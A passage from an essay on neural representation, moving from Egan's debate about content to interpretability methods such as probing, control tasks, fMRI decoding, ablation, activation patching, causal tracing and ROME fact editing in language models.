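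A story about a textbook illustrates the fifth premise. A mechanism called Visua has states that correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism has states that correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the creatures there to see. The editor of a textbook on Visua wants a new edition that will sell on both planets, so the author writes that the states represent "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers find the new word awkward and need an appendix to relate it to their original questions. Egan concludes that we choose a description of content for its local audience, while the account of the mechanism applies everywhere.

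The story makes it plausible that scientists have some choice about how general a description to use, but it doesn't show that they can choose whatever they like, since "edgedow" still excludes smells and sounds. Orlandi makes a similar objection to Egan's argument from indeterminacy. We may not be able to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests.

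Mistakes look like a harder problem for Egan. In poor light, a shadow may produce the state that normally goes with an edge, even though the filter is working normally and doing its usual calculation. Egan says that the mechanism misrepresents the shadow as an edge, but only relative to the task of seeing what is where, for which that calculation is no longer enough. This seems complete as an account of what happened, because a shadow can produce the same sharp change in intensity as an edge.

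A reader of Egan's summary of her book objected that she reintroduces content. The reader argued that scientists begin with an ability such as seeing objects, which already involves getting things right or wrong, and use it to decide which causes and correlations matter. Egan replied that an explanation of an ability need not use the same terms as its description. That seems correct, but anyone who asks whether a perceiver made a mistake, and not just what caused the response, has to say what the perceiver took the scene to be.

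### Two kinds of face cell

Heemskerk accepts the first two premises and tries to show that content can meet Egan's conditions. He uses a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of brain cells that respond to faces in macaques. Chang and Tsao labelled landmarks by hand on images of 200 faces. They then used principal components analysis, a statistical method for finding the main ways in which a set of examples varies, to reduce the landmark positions to 25 numbers. The first number reflected the hairline, face width and eye height together. Another 25 numbers described what they called appearance, including features such as skin texture and colour. Each face thus became a list of 50 numbers, and software could generate new faces by choosing the numbers at random.

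Chang and Tsao recorded each cell's response to many such faces and worked out how strongly it responded to each of the 50 dimensions. These 50 weights form the cell's axis. In their model, the cell multiplies each of the face's numbers by the corresponding weight and adds the results, an operation called a dot product. On average, a cell encoded about six of the dimensions. Most cells in an area called ML/MF responded to shape, and most in another area, AM, responded to appearance, though each area had some cells of the other kind.

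Chang and Tsao wrote that the difference between the areas lies in the axes, "not in the coding scheme". Heemskerk takes this as a counterexample to Egan's third premise. Both kinds of cell compute the same function, so their function can't distinguish them. Their location can't either, since the two kinds are partly mixed together. He concludes that Chang and Tsao distinguish them by content, as cells for shape and cells for appearance.

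But it isn't clear that the cells compute the same function. Suppose a face is described by only two numbers, 2 for shape and 3 for appearance. A cell that responds only to shape has the axis (1, 0), so its output is 1 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 2. A cell that responds only to appearance has the axis (0, 1), so its output is 3. A mathematical function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, and these two cells give different outputs for the same input. "Taking a dot product with a fixed axis" describes a family of functions, just as "multiplying by a fixed number" describes both doubling and tripling. Similarly, two neurons in one layer of an artificial network often take dot products of the same activations with different weights, but that doesn't mean they compute the same function.

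Heemskerk anticipates this objection. He allows that a fine-grained description of the function might include the axis, but replies that no mathematical principle determines the weights of the axis. Chang and Tsao found the weights by observing how each cell responded to features of faces. If we leave those features out, he says, the weights seem arbitrary and we learn very little from them about how the cell helps the monkey recognise a face.

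This is a good reason to mention faces in the explanation, but the counterexample still fails. The third premise is about what makes two states different, and the weights make them different regardless of how anyone discovered the weights.

Heemskerk could make the stronger point that the axis (1, 0) belongs to a shape cell only because shape comes first in the list of numbers. If Chang and Tsao had put appearance first, the same axis would have belonged to an appearance cell. We therefore can't identify either kind of cell from its weights until we know which property of a face each number measures. Egan can accept this too, because her theory proper includes facts about which external properties go with which internal states. She could add that the 50 numbers are the experimenters' description of an image, whereas a cell's inputs are signals from other cells. A full account of how each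 cell combines those signals could distinguish the two kinds without mentioning faces.

Chang and Tsao's study gives us a reason to include properties of faces in an explanation of face recognition, but not yet a reason to include content, since content can be false. Their model predicts how strongly a cell will respond to a face, but nothing in the model would make that response a mistake. To call the response a mistake, we would need a further claim, for example that the cell's function is to signal the real shape of a face and that odd lighting has made it respond to a shape that isn't there.

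Heemskerk answers the fifth premise by limiting content to what the rest of the system can decode, which may be less than an experimenter can. For example, a neuron might fire 50 times a second in response to green and 100 times in response to blue. An experimenter could use a recording to tell the colours apart. But if the cells that receive the neuron's signal respond to any rate above 50 as if it were 50, the rest of the brain cannot decode the difference between green and blue from this neuron's signal. Heemskerk would therefore leave that difference out of the neuron's content.

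An advantage of this rule is that it relies on facts about the brain instead of a scientist's preferences. It also supports Egan's view of much ordinary scientific talk. Heemskerk thinks "shape" can be part of the theory because Chang and Tsao gave it a precise technical definition. They gave no such definition of "face", so he regards the statement that these cells represent faces as a gloss.

Applying the rule requires evidence that is often missing. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers can reconstruct a face from the activity of about 200 cells in a monkey's brain, but Heemskerk acknowledges that further tests are needed to determine whether the brain itself recovers the same information.

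The rule also fails to settle the case of Visua and its twin. The two mechanisms send the same signals to downstream cells, so those cells can decode exactly as much on either planet. How much they can decode therefore doesn't determine whether the content is an edge or a shadow. Heemskerk tries to show that a change in content would always bring a change in the system. He imagines that all faces become as flat as a mannequin's but each gives off its own sound, and that the face cells start to carry information about these sounds. The monkey would then either fail to recognise faces or recognise them by a different method. But in this example the cells have begun to respond to a different kind of input, while Egan's argument needs only a case in which the surroundings differ and the processing stays the same.

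Heemskerk could reply that some indeterminacy is harmless. He notes that scientists can often model the same neurons with several mathematical functions, and Egan doesn't treat those functions as a mere gloss.

### Can the vehicles be real if the content is a gloss?

Egan is a realist about vehicles, meaning she thinks the structures inside the brain and the computations they take part in exist whether or not anyone interprets them. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that this is hard to reconcile with her view of content, because neuroscientists rely on content to find the vehicles. They look for activity that correlates with something in the experiment, such as a feature of a stimulus, and provisionally treat the activity as representing it. Further work may then lead them to decide that the timing of a cell's signals matters more than the rate, or that the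 vehicle is a large population of cells rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies think it is only a "verbal maneuver" to count the vehicles as part of the theory while leaving out the content that guided the search for them.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that provisional content can guide a search. A scientist might guess that certain cells represent edges, find out exactly what they respond to, and then revise the guess. But it doesn't follow that the cells have that content essentially. She also distinguishes content from the variable in the experiment. The relation between a cell and a feature of the stimulus, usually a causal one, is an essential part of her theory. It helps determine the content, but she denies that it is the content.

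Egan is right that how we discover something need not be part of what it is. Mace and Roskies accept that a finished theory might describe some piece of neural tissue in purely causal language. They object that an account of the science should cover how scientists arrive at that theory, and that scientists cannot do this without content. Their claim and Egan's could both be true.

Shagrir challenges a different part of Egan's realism, her claim that the mathematical function belongs to the theory proper. The earlier example of a component that computes either OR or AND, depending on how we group its states, suggested that content might determine which function a system computes. Shagrir imagines such a component in a robot arm, with inputs from sensors on the left and right of its gripping surface. Its output is high if either input is high. If high signals stand for pressure, a high output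 means pressure on at least one side, and we would explain the arm's movement by OR. If low signals stand for pressure, a low output means pressure on both sides, and we would explain the movement by AND. If only content can determine which description applies, and content is a gloss, then the function is partly a gloss too.

Shagrir acknowledges that other philosophers appeal to causal connections or facts about the environment instead. It seems Egan could do the same, since how the sensors respond to pressure is a causal fact, but Shagrir says that Egan has not yet given her own answer.

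Mace and Roskies's objection also applies to artificial networks, even though researchers can read every activation. A full list of BERT's activations doesn't show which of them work together as a vehicle, which might be a single number or a pattern across hundreds. To look for a vehicle for "verb", researchers usually start with sentences in which someone has already labelled the verbs, so they begin with a content in mind. If Egan is right, they should be able to drop the label once they have found a pattern and still show that changing the pattern has a consistent effect on later layers. If they can't, the label may be the only reason to group those activations together.

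## What does decoding information from a network show?

Researchers looking for a vehicle for "verb" in BERT usually begin with a probe. They run sentences with labelled parts of speech through the network and record the activations for every word at one layer. The smaller of the two original versions of BERT has 768 activations per token at each layer. They then train the probe to predict the labels from these numbers, keeping the network's own weights fixed.

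*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard kind of probe, a linear probe. For each label, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The softmax function turns these totals into probabilities. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct label. With natural logarithms, −log p for a noun is 0.11 if the probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.9, but 2.30 if it gives 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the cross-entropy the most. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on sentences they kept out of the training set.

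A probe's accuracy means little until we know how often a guess would be right. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give language models a list that pairs items with tasks, add some distracting text, and then ask which task goes with one of the items. There are 25 possible tasks, so a random guess is right 4% of the time. But a probe that detected only which six tasks were on the list could be right 17% of the time by guessing among them, so they use 17% as their baseline.

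Testing a probe on held-out examples can also miss errors, because these examples usually resemble the training data. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for the position of the object the robot has to handle. If that object was a red mug in every training example, the probe may have learned only to locate red mugs, and testing it on more examples with the same mug would not reveal the mistake.

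### Why processing cannot add information

Let Z be the property we are interested in, such as a word's part of speech. Its entropy, H(Z), measures how uncertain we are about it. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Z|R) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know R. The information that R carries about Z is H(Z) − H(Z|R).

Now let R be the network's state just before its output, S the scores that it computes from R for the possible answers, and Ẑ the answer with the highest score. Anyone who knows R can work out S, so R allows every guess about Z that S would allow. In the same way, anyone who knows S can work out Ẑ. It follows that

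H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ)

Each step of processing can preserve information about Z or lose it, but can't add any.

Ravulapalli and Chadha use a small example to show where information can be lost. Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and R is a copy of Z. The network gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. Answer 0 always scores higher, so the network is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on R is always right, even when the network is wrong. But the second score also determines Z exactly, so the scores S keep all the information about Z, and it is lost only when the network picks the answer with the highest score.

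Probes often succeed where the network fails. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that a probe identified the right task on 73% of the trials that gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got wrong. To test whether a model can have the answer and lose it on the way to the output scores, they trained one decoder on the final state of a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, and another on its scores. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the decoders were right 14% and 18% of the time, respectively, which gives no sign that the state held more information than the scores. The test was weak, because both figures are close to the accuracy of guessing among the six listed tasks.

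BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so no layer can hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They also prove that if no two sentences produce identical activations, which is almost certain, the activations for a whole sentence hold exactly as much information as its words. A probe therefore can't show that BERT has gained information about verbs that was missing from the text.

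Processing can change how easy the information is to extract. Suppose a layer has two units, each either 0 or 1, and the property is present when exactly one of them is 1. The units determine the property completely, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A probe with a hidden layer can classify all four correctly, so whether the property is decodable depends on the kind of probe.

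Researchers disagree about which kind of probe to use, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved. Some prefer simple probes, so that they can attribute a success to the activations rather than the probe. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the best-performing probe available, however complex. They point out that a probe's cross-entropy equals H(Z|R) plus a term for the probe's own error, which is never negative. If H(Z) is 3 bits, a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits shows that the activations carry at least 2.5 bits about Z. A better probe, with a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits, raises that minimum to 2.6 bits.

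They are right if the question is how much information a layer holds. But their theorem makes that question less interesting, and they accept that "ease of extraction" still needs a proper definition. Their experiments also suggest that parts of speech are a poor test of what BERT does with context. They compared BERT with a control that represented each word without its context, and BERT gave the higher estimate of information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. They conclude that most words, unlike "waltzes", are not very ambiguous.

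### Information that the network does not use

A probe, whether simple or complex, can't show that a network uses the information the probe decodes. For example, suppose a layer has two units, a and b, each either 0 or 1. The network's output copies a, and a and b are equal on 90% of inputs. A probe that reads only b can then predict a with 90% accuracy, even though the network doesn't use b to produce its output.

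A probe trained on both units to predict b is right every time, because it can put all its weight on b. A probe trained only on a is right 90% of the time. Yet changing b never changes the output. If 0 and 1 are equally common in both units, knowing the layer's activations removes all uncertainty about b, while knowing the output leaves 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty, which is consistent with the inequality.

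The first probe succeeds using a unit that has no effect on the output. The second uses a unit that does affect the output, but the probe succeeds only because that unit happens to correlate with b. If b marked verbs, and a marked another property that most verbs and few nouns have, the second probe would seem to find verbs in a unit that responds to something else. Held-out inputs of the same kind would give the same two scores, so they could not reveal either error.

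Real networks can contain units like b. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment in which the features a probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those the model's output was sensitive to.

### Is the probe doing the work?

A powerful probe could also succeed by recognising each word and memorising its usual label, for example that "walk" is normally a verb. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) found a way to measure this, using ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. For their control task, they gave each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred, so "waltzes" might always count as a preposition. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe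 can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted real parts of speech about equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units predicted arbitrary labels almost as well. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this size did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

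As the table shows, cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech but reduced accuracy on the grammatical-dependency task. Penalising large weights worked at some settings. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and units during training. It did not reliably help.

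Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify from the first layer, which could explain the probe's slightly higher accuracy there.

Accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it fell substantially when the same probes ran on a network with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues reject the worry that a probe might learn the task from the activations instead of finding the information in them, because their framework does not distinguish between the two. Researchers still use control tasks, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and Barez and colleagues recommend reporting them as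 standard practice. They also suggest measures that account for both a probe's accuracy and its complexity, so that a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

A control task can show that a probe has the capacity to memorise, but it can't show whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. In the two-unit example, a probe that reads b needs only one weight and a constant, so it can't memorise a vocabulary, but it still decodes information that the network doesn't use.

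### Predicting activations from features

Even a simple probe may detect parts of speech indirectly, through the identity of the word. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) address this by reversing the direction of the probe. Their "encoding probe" uses regression to predict the activations from features of the input, such as word meanings and parts of speech. They measure the share of the variation in the activations that the regression fails to predict, then leave out one set of features, refit the regression, and see how much that share rises. If leaving out the syntactic features doesn't raise it, syntax adds nothing that the word features don't already supply.

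In BERT it did rise, so the activations reflected some syntax beyond what the word features could explain. Leaving out the word features made a bigger difference.

The encoding probe also puts different features on a common scale. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and counting every category equally. These figures can't be compared, because the two tasks differ in difficulty. With the encoding probe, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity. Shen and colleagues then trained a version of the model to identify speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds better than chance, but leaving them out of the regression barely affected its predictions. Without the speaker's identity, the regression could predict almost nothing.

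The size of a feature set affects its apparent contribution. Shen and colleagues described each word with 100 numbers. When they compressed these to 25, the word features kept about 57% of their contribution in wav2vec2. They therefore trust comparisons of one feature across models more than rankings of different features within one model.

A feature can also explain a lot of variation without affecting the output. In the two-unit layer, leaving out either a or b raises the unexplained share from 0 to 18%, but only a affects the output. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational and can't establish what role a feature plays in the model's computations.

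### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about brains. In a typical experiment, people look at pictures in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers then train a linear classifier to identify the kind of picture a person was looking at from the pattern across many voxels. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) argues that many researchers rely on a principle it calls the "decoder's dictum". The dictum is that if we can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, we have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

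A reasonable argument supports the dictum. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to decode it. The signals leaving the eye already contain all the information the visual system can act on, but in a format that is hard for later neurons to use, so much of vision consists of reformatting. On a common view, a neuron decodes a pattern by adding up its inputs with different weights, which is roughly what a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can extract the information, a neuron presumably could too.

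Ritchie and colleagues accept that linear classifiers are biologically plausible but call them "informationally greedy", because they exploit any difference they can find between conditions. For example, neuroscientists already know that cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, respond to the orientation of lines, and classifiers can decode orientation from scans of V1. But the classifiers may be using something other than V1's representation of orientation. Cells with similar preferences sit together in columns about 2 mm across in humans, and voxels are typically larger than that, so it is unclear how the classifiers succeed. They may depend on a slight unevenness in how voxels sample the columns, on a bias in V1's map of the visual field, or on activity caused by the edges of the picture.

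Higher decoding accuracy also doesn't show that an area specialises in the information decoded. In one study, a classifier decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, which specialises in motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Failing to decode information doesn't mean it is absent. Researchers could not decode the identity of a face from scans of one area in macaques, although recordings from single cells show that the information is strongly present there.

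Some of these problems come from scanners and don't affect research on artificial networks. But a probe on a network can just as easily use information that the network itself doesn't use. A linear probe resembles a unit in the next layer even more closely than it resembles a neuron, because the unit also takes a weighted sum of activations. Training, however, fits the unit's weights to the network's task and the probe's weights to the researcher's labels. In the two-unit example, the output puts all its weight on a, and the probe for b puts all its weight on b.

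### Who receives the information?

De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, draw on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a signal passes from a transmitter through a channel to a receiver. They argue that a signal is information only for a receiver that can decode it. An encrypted message, for example, is noise to someone without the key. Most brain-imaging studies implicitly treat the experimenter as the receiver, but the important question is what the rest of the cortex can receive. They call what the experimenter can decode "potential information" and what the brain uses "actual information".

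The brain's wiring is one reason why an experimenter may be able to decode information that the brain itself might not be able to use. V1 sends signals to a neighbouring area, V2, but each part of V2 receives them from only a small region of V1. A classifier often combines signals from the whole of V1, which perhaps nothing in V2 could do. V1 also contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring places. An experimenter can use the map to work out where an object is, but it is hard to see how a cell elsewhere in the brain could detect that two cells in V1 are side by side. A brain-damaged patient known as DF still has such a map, yet has severe difficulty judging where objects are in relation to each other.

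Heemskerk's rule about content has the same problem, although in an artificial network researchers can at least look up which later units receive an activation.

Sometimes the experimenter is the right receiver. De-Wit and colleagues give the example of using a scan to find out whether a patient in a coma is still conscious. The scan only has to inform the doctor, regardless of what the rest of the patient's brain does with the activity it measures. Similarly, an engineer worried about privacy may only want to know whether a speech model's activations reveal who was speaking.

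### Linking decoding to behaviour

Ritchie and colleagues want neuroscientists to keep using decoding but to connect it to behaviour, because behaviour depends on how the brain decodes its own signals. A simple correlation with behaviour is not enough, since a brain area may carry information that is only correlated with the information the brain uses. In the two-unit network, for example, unit b matches the output on 90% of inputs without affecting it. Ritchie and colleagues ask instead for a psychologically plausible model of how people get from a pattern of activity to a response.

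One such model uses the boundary that a linear classifier draws between two categories. Patterns close to the boundary are more ambiguous than patterns far from it, and people generally respond more slowly to ambiguous cases. If the brain draws a similar boundary, people should be quicker to categorise objects whose patterns lie further from it. Ritchie and Carlson set out this approach in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*.

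Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested whether information decoded from areas across much of the visual brain was related to behaviour. Fifteen people were scanned while they looked at 92 pictures of animate and inanimate objects and did an unrelated task. Fifty other people categorised the same pictures online as quickly as they could. For each voxel, the researchers trained a classifier on the small cluster of voxels around it and tested whether it could decode animacy. They then correlated each picture's distance from the classifier's boundary with how long the online participants took to categorise the picture.

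They could decode animacy at 11,745 voxels, but distance predicted reaction times for animate objects at only 6,410. In a second experiment, with 118 pictures and 15 participants, the figures were 8,824 and 2,015. For inanimate objects, distance did not predict reaction times anywhere in either experiment. They could also tell humans from animals at 4,863 voxels, but found no link with reaction times at any of them.

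Grootswagers and colleagues warn that a missing correlation doesn't show that the brain doesn't use the information. The brain might use it in a different task, or combine signals over a larger area than their classifiers did. The correlations they did find could also have another source. For example, larger or more colourful objects might be easier to recognise and also lie further from the boundary. In *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019) chose pictures in which shape and animacy varied independently, and again found that distance correlated with reaction times. This makes shape a less likely explanation.

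An area may have the right kind of pattern but play no direct part in the decision, and this possibility is harder to rule out. Grootswagers and colleagues found correlations in V4, an intermediate visual area. The brain may base fast decisions directly on V4, or V4 may pass on the structure of its activity to later areas that guide the response. Distance would predict reaction times in either case. Grootswagers and colleagues conclude that the critical test requires a causal method, such as using magnetic pulses to interfere with the areas they identified.

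## What do ablation and activation patching show?

Causal tests like those Grootswagers and colleagues called for are much easier to run on an artificial network than on a brain. Researchers can intervene on a component without knowing what it represents. In a language model such as GPT-2, each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. For each token, the heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total. A researcher can change the output of one head or MLP, a single neuron inside an MLP, or the whole running total at one token and layer.

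### Removing a component

Millière and Buckner trace ablation to the early connectionists, who disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually, much as it does in a damaged brain. Researchers now usually disable particular components. If performance collapses without one, that component presumably matters.

Ablation has to replace an activation with another value, because a network can't run with a number missing. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over many inputs, and resampling ablation uses its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, which has no special meaning for an activation.

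Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 when a statement is true and 1 when it is false, and a higher activation pushes the model towards answering "true". Setting the neuron to zero removes the evidence that a statement is true, but it also pushes the model towards "false" more strongly than a false statement would. Setting it to the mean, 2, favours neither answer. Resampling replaces the activation with its value on another statement, either 3 or 1, so on a true statement it either changes nothing or reverses the neuron's effect.

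Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They use pairs of statements that are identical except that one is true and the other false. Let m be the midpoint between the neuron's two values, and Δ its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. Replacing the activation with v gives a "dose" of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the opposite statement. For the true statement above, zero ablation gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(1 − 3) = −2, which pushes the neuron past its value on the opposite statement. Even mean ablation can overshoot on a particular pair of statements. If the neuron's values are 2.6 and 2.4, replacing 2.6 with the overall mean of 2 gives a dose of −5.

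### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching gives researchers more control than ablation over what they change. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Ablating a component might make the answer wrong because the component deals with the Colosseum, with English, or with statements about location. In patching, the researcher chooses a second input that differs in only one of these ways. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, and an Italian version of the original prompt changes the language.

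The researcher first runs the model on a clean input, which produces the behaviour of interest, and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on a corrupted input, which doesn't produce the behaviour. A third run uses the corrupted input again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the saved one from the clean run and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the output moves back towards the clean answer, the copied activation made a difference. Repeating this last step for each component maps where the difference between the two inputs matters.

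Researchers often measure the output by its logit difference. A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next token before the softmax step, and the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. A recovery score then compares the three runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has restored half of what the corruption removed. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses a score of this form to study how models read values from bar charts. It doesn't limit the score to between 0 and 1, because a patched run can favour the right answer more strongly than the clean run.

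The recovery score for the same patch depends on the measure. If the model could give only these two answers, the logit differences of −2, 1 and 4 would correspond to probabilities of 0.12, 0.73 and 0.98 for the right one, and recovery measured by probability would be 0.71. Measured by accuracy, recovery would be complete, because the right answer now has the higher logit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. But a patch that damages the model until the two answers have equal logits gives a logit difference of 0, and therefore a recovery of 0.33, without restoring anything. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this.

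### Restoring and breaking are different tests

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also copy a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour survives without the clean activation. The first method is closer to a test of sufficiency and the second to a test of necessity, and a component can pass either test and fail the other.

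A different two-unit network outputs 1 if either a or b is 1. On the clean input, both are 1. Setting only one of them to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1, but setting both to 0 does. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. On a corrupted input where both units are 0, copying in the clean value of either one restores the output.

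If the output is 1 only when a and b are both 1, the results are reversed. Setting either unit to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, but if both units have been set to 0, restoring just one of them to 1 leaves the output at 0.

The tests can disagree even without redundancy. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that the effect of patching depends on how much a component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on how large the contribution is on one of them. A component that adds 5 to the logit difference on both inputs will seem irrelevant under patching but very important under ablation.

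Restoring a late component can also be sufficient to recover an answer that depends on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone in a corrupted run recovers the answer, because its clean value already reflects the head's output. But corrupting the head in a clean run would break the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore objects when researchers patch a set of components, see the output change, and call that set "the mechanism". Other sets might have been equally sufficient, and the patch doesn't show what would have happened without this set.

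### Tracing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They gave it 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that encode its subject, here the Space Needle. They then restored the state from the uncorrupted run at one token and one layer at a time, a method they called causal tracing.

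The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. Restoring only the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them.

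Meng and colleagues also restored the state at a low layer while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that the effect had passed through the MLPs. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name. They also developed ROME, which edits the weights of one MLP so that the model outputs, for example, that the Space Needle is in Paris.

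More recent examples suggest that tracing results depend heavily on the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the answer "Paris" to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a prompt that called the tower "the most iconic structure". These are only a few examples, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model stores each fact in one layer. Tracing may instead find the layers that mattered most for processing a particular sentence.

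### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should also show where to edit the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They calculated a recovery score for each fact at each layer. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying the edit at nine layers, and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

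At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

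They suggest that many layers could store a fact, although only some do. An edit to one layer might then override information that the model normally gets from another. On this view, tracing can correctly identify which states carried the information in a particular run and still be a poor predictor of where an edit will work.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that how well tracing effects predict the best layers to edit depends on the model. It studied two models that generate text by filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Across the layers of LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing kept working well in layers where tracing effects had already faded. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing an individual fact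 predicts how well an edit to that fact will work. Averages for whole layers can be highly correlated even if tracing doesn't predict the success of individual edits. The safest way to choose a layer to edit is to try several and measure the results.

### When the rest of the network compensates

Real networks can behave like the either-or network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a seven-billion-weight version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at a time, replacing it with values from 15 other prompts, and compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much the ablation changes that logit, including through its effects on later layers.

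For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be at least as large, since removing one layer could also disrupt later ones. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the heads in layer 20 contribute more. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a component is unimportant because ablating it does little.

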